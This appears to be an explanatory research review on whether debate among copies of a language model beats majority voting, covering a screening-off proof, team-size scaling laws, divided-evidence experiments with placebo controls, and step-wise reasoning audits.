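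2. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | M, S) = P(M | Y, S) × P(Y | S) / P(M | S). By step 1, this equals P(Y | S), so reading M doesn't change the probability of any answer.
3. The next copy writes its message using S, M and new random draws. The same argument applies to this message and to every later one.

An ideal reasoner who already has the shared evidence S therefore learns nothing about the right answer Y from the whole conversation. In Reichenbach's terms, S screens off the messages from Y.

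Real copies are not ideal reasoners, so a message can help them even when it contains nothing that didn't already follow from the question. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. A copy may miss the factors and wrongly answer yes. If another copy writes that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the first can confirm this with one multiplication instead of searching for the factors itself.

Messages can also help by prompting a copy to work on the problem again, even if they contain nothing useful. In either case, the copy might have done as well by using the same amount of computation on its own. So the proof doesn't predict whether debate or voting will be more accurate for the same number of tokens.

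### One peer or 29

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether the amount of communication matters. Copies answered alone, then had two chances to revise after reading their own and their teammates' answers. On GSM8K, the school math test that Choi and colleagues also used, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 points with 29 peers.

Much of this gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering. The prompts asked for the answer first, so most of the models had no such chance until the revision rounds. A single copy working alone with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points. The two models that always reasoned first gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points from revision in teams of five, averaged over five tests, while the largest gain among the others was 20.9.

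The remaining 14 points can't be attributed to the peers, because the study had no condition in which copies reread and revised their finished answers without peers, and a larger token budget isn't equivalent to that. The gains were equal with one peer and with 29, but this doesn't show whether the peers helped, since 29 copies of a model may produce little that one copy wouldn't.

The same two researchers, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), included the missing condition in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They gave some copies of Qwen2.5-7B their own previous answer instead of a peer's, a version of the matched solo control. In this study, the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. On GSM-Hard, a version of the school problems with larger numbers, a single copy was right about 10% of the time. Teams whose members revised alone and then voted gained 18.2 points, and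 teams that debated gained 16.4, so communication was not needed for the gain on this test.

### A scaling law for team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna also propose a formula for how the effective number of copies changes with team size. The paper's title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people working in larger groups each contributed less. The formula is the one for the effective number given earlier, except that the correlation can now fall as the team grows. If the correlation in a team of N copies is cN^(−β), the effective number is

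N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

When β is 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more slowly than N. When β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

In the main version of this law, the correlation measures how often copies give the same answer to a question, whether right or wrong. The table shows the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard and the formula's effective number for 30 copies.

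| What each copy read before its last answer | c | β | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.43 | 0.249 | 4.7 |
| Its own earlier answer | 0.34 | 0.252 | 5.8 |
| Copies' answers to other questions | 0.33 | 0.272 | 6.3 |
| Other copies' answers to this question | 0.57 | 0.014 | 1.8 |

The third row is a placebo, in which copies read messages about as long as the real ones but on the wrong subject. This had nearly the same effect as rereading their own answers, while real messages made the answers much more alike. According to the paper's model of conformity, agreement depends on the number of peers each copy reads multiplied by the number of rounds. Ten copies reached similar agreement on this test, between 0.66 and 0.69, whether each read two peers for six rounds or four peers for three rounds.

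The effective number can fall when answers improve, as when 30 copies all switch to the right answer, and variety is useless if all 30 answers are wrong. A low number can also occur without interaction. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen copies that had never communicated had an effective number of at most about 1.1.

The formula can be useful for planning. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of up to five copies, and its predictions for teams of 7 to 30 were off by an average of 5.5% for Qwen and 5.8% and 11.9% for two other model families. For those two families, assuming a constant correlation was nearly as accurate, with errors of 6.6% and 14.1%.

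### Divided evidence

Communication can help most when copies have different information. Suppose three copies each see a different toss of a fair coin and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One toss reveals nothing about the answer, so a vote can do no better than chance. If the copies tell one another what they saw, all three can answer with certainty.

*PACE* tested this with a task in which five copies of Llama3.1-8B had to choose among four candidates. All the copies saw four facts that favored the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further facts, which together favored the right one. A copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time, so the model could usually solve the problem when no sharing was needed.

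| Method | Share correct |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Vote over five copies with partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote over partial evidence, with nearly the same budget as the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate among copies with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| The same debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| Choosing at random | 25.0% |

A vote is a weak baseline for measuring the benefit of communication here, because partial evidence points to the wrong candidate and adding votes makes that candidate more certain to win. The debate seems to show a large benefit compared with a vote, but anything that makes the copies change their answers will move their accuracy up toward 25%. Placebo messages, which were about other problems, did this better than real messages. When a copy and all four of its peers had named the wrong candidate, the copy changed its answer 4% of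 the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with the placebo.

All five copies mentioned every private fact they had in only 6% of the problems. A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, was always right when given all the evidence but never when the evidence was divided. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning instead of messages.

The placebo was an imperfect control because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate. The same four candidate names also appeared in every problem, so messages from other problems could still suggest an answer. The models were small, and more capable ones may share evidence better. Still, the experiment shows that a group can outperform a vote that uses similar compute without using the content of its members' messages.

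### Tools, checkable steps and mixed teams

Copies that start with the same evidence can get different evidence as they work. If one runs a program or searches the web, the result is new information for the others, and the proof above no longer applies.

Tools can also stop copies from abandoning right answers. Let g be the probability that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer, and h the probability that it spoils a right one. If a share p of copies are right, the expected change in that share is

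(1 − p)g − ph,

which is positive only when p is below g/(g + h). With g = 0.3 and h = 0.1, discussion helps copies that are right 60% of the time and harms those that are right 90% of the time, because the threshold is 75%. A test that blocked nine tenths of the harmful changes and none of the helpful ones would raise the threshold to 97%.

Copies that don't communicate could use the same test, for instance to discard programs that fail before voting on the rest, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same tools. *PACE* mentions a published result of 96.5% against 57.0% in which the tools were not matched. It lists tools and divided evidence as settings where communication might help, but doesn't claim that anyone has established a gain. In its most encouraging result, from a small exploratory test on 80 Python problems with divided evidence and verification, debate scored 8.7 points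 higher than the placebo (95% interval −1.3 to 18.8).

The evidence is stronger for comparing copies' reasoning step by step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each copy's reasoning into steps and merged the steps that matched. Wherever the copies diverged, a separate model called the auditor read the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chose the better-supported branch. This beat a majority vote by about 3.2 points on average across four multi-agent systems and four tests. On GSM8K problems where at least one copy was right but the majority was wrong, so a majority vote would always fail, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97% of the time.

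This fits the example of the prime number, where checking a factorization is easier than finding one. But some of the auditor's advantage may come from its extra training on cases with known answers and from additional model calls that a vote doesn't need. The auditor also can't help when no copy finds the right answer, and on GSM8K its gain shrank from 3.3–4.1 points with a weak model to 0.4–0.7 points with a stronger one. Such an audit doesn't require the copies to talk to one another, because a single reader can compare reasoning they wrote separately.

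Mixed teams can also improve answers, again often without communication. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined rough numerical estimates from five different models, the average error was 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. On questions with a single right answer, their best mixed team was right 83.2% of the time, well above its average member but below its strongest, which was right 86.8% of the time. The members of both teams answered separately, so the gains came from combining models that made different errors. But in an exploratory test in *PACE*, mixing Llama and Qwen models reduced the correlation between their right and wrong answers by 0.175 and raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points.
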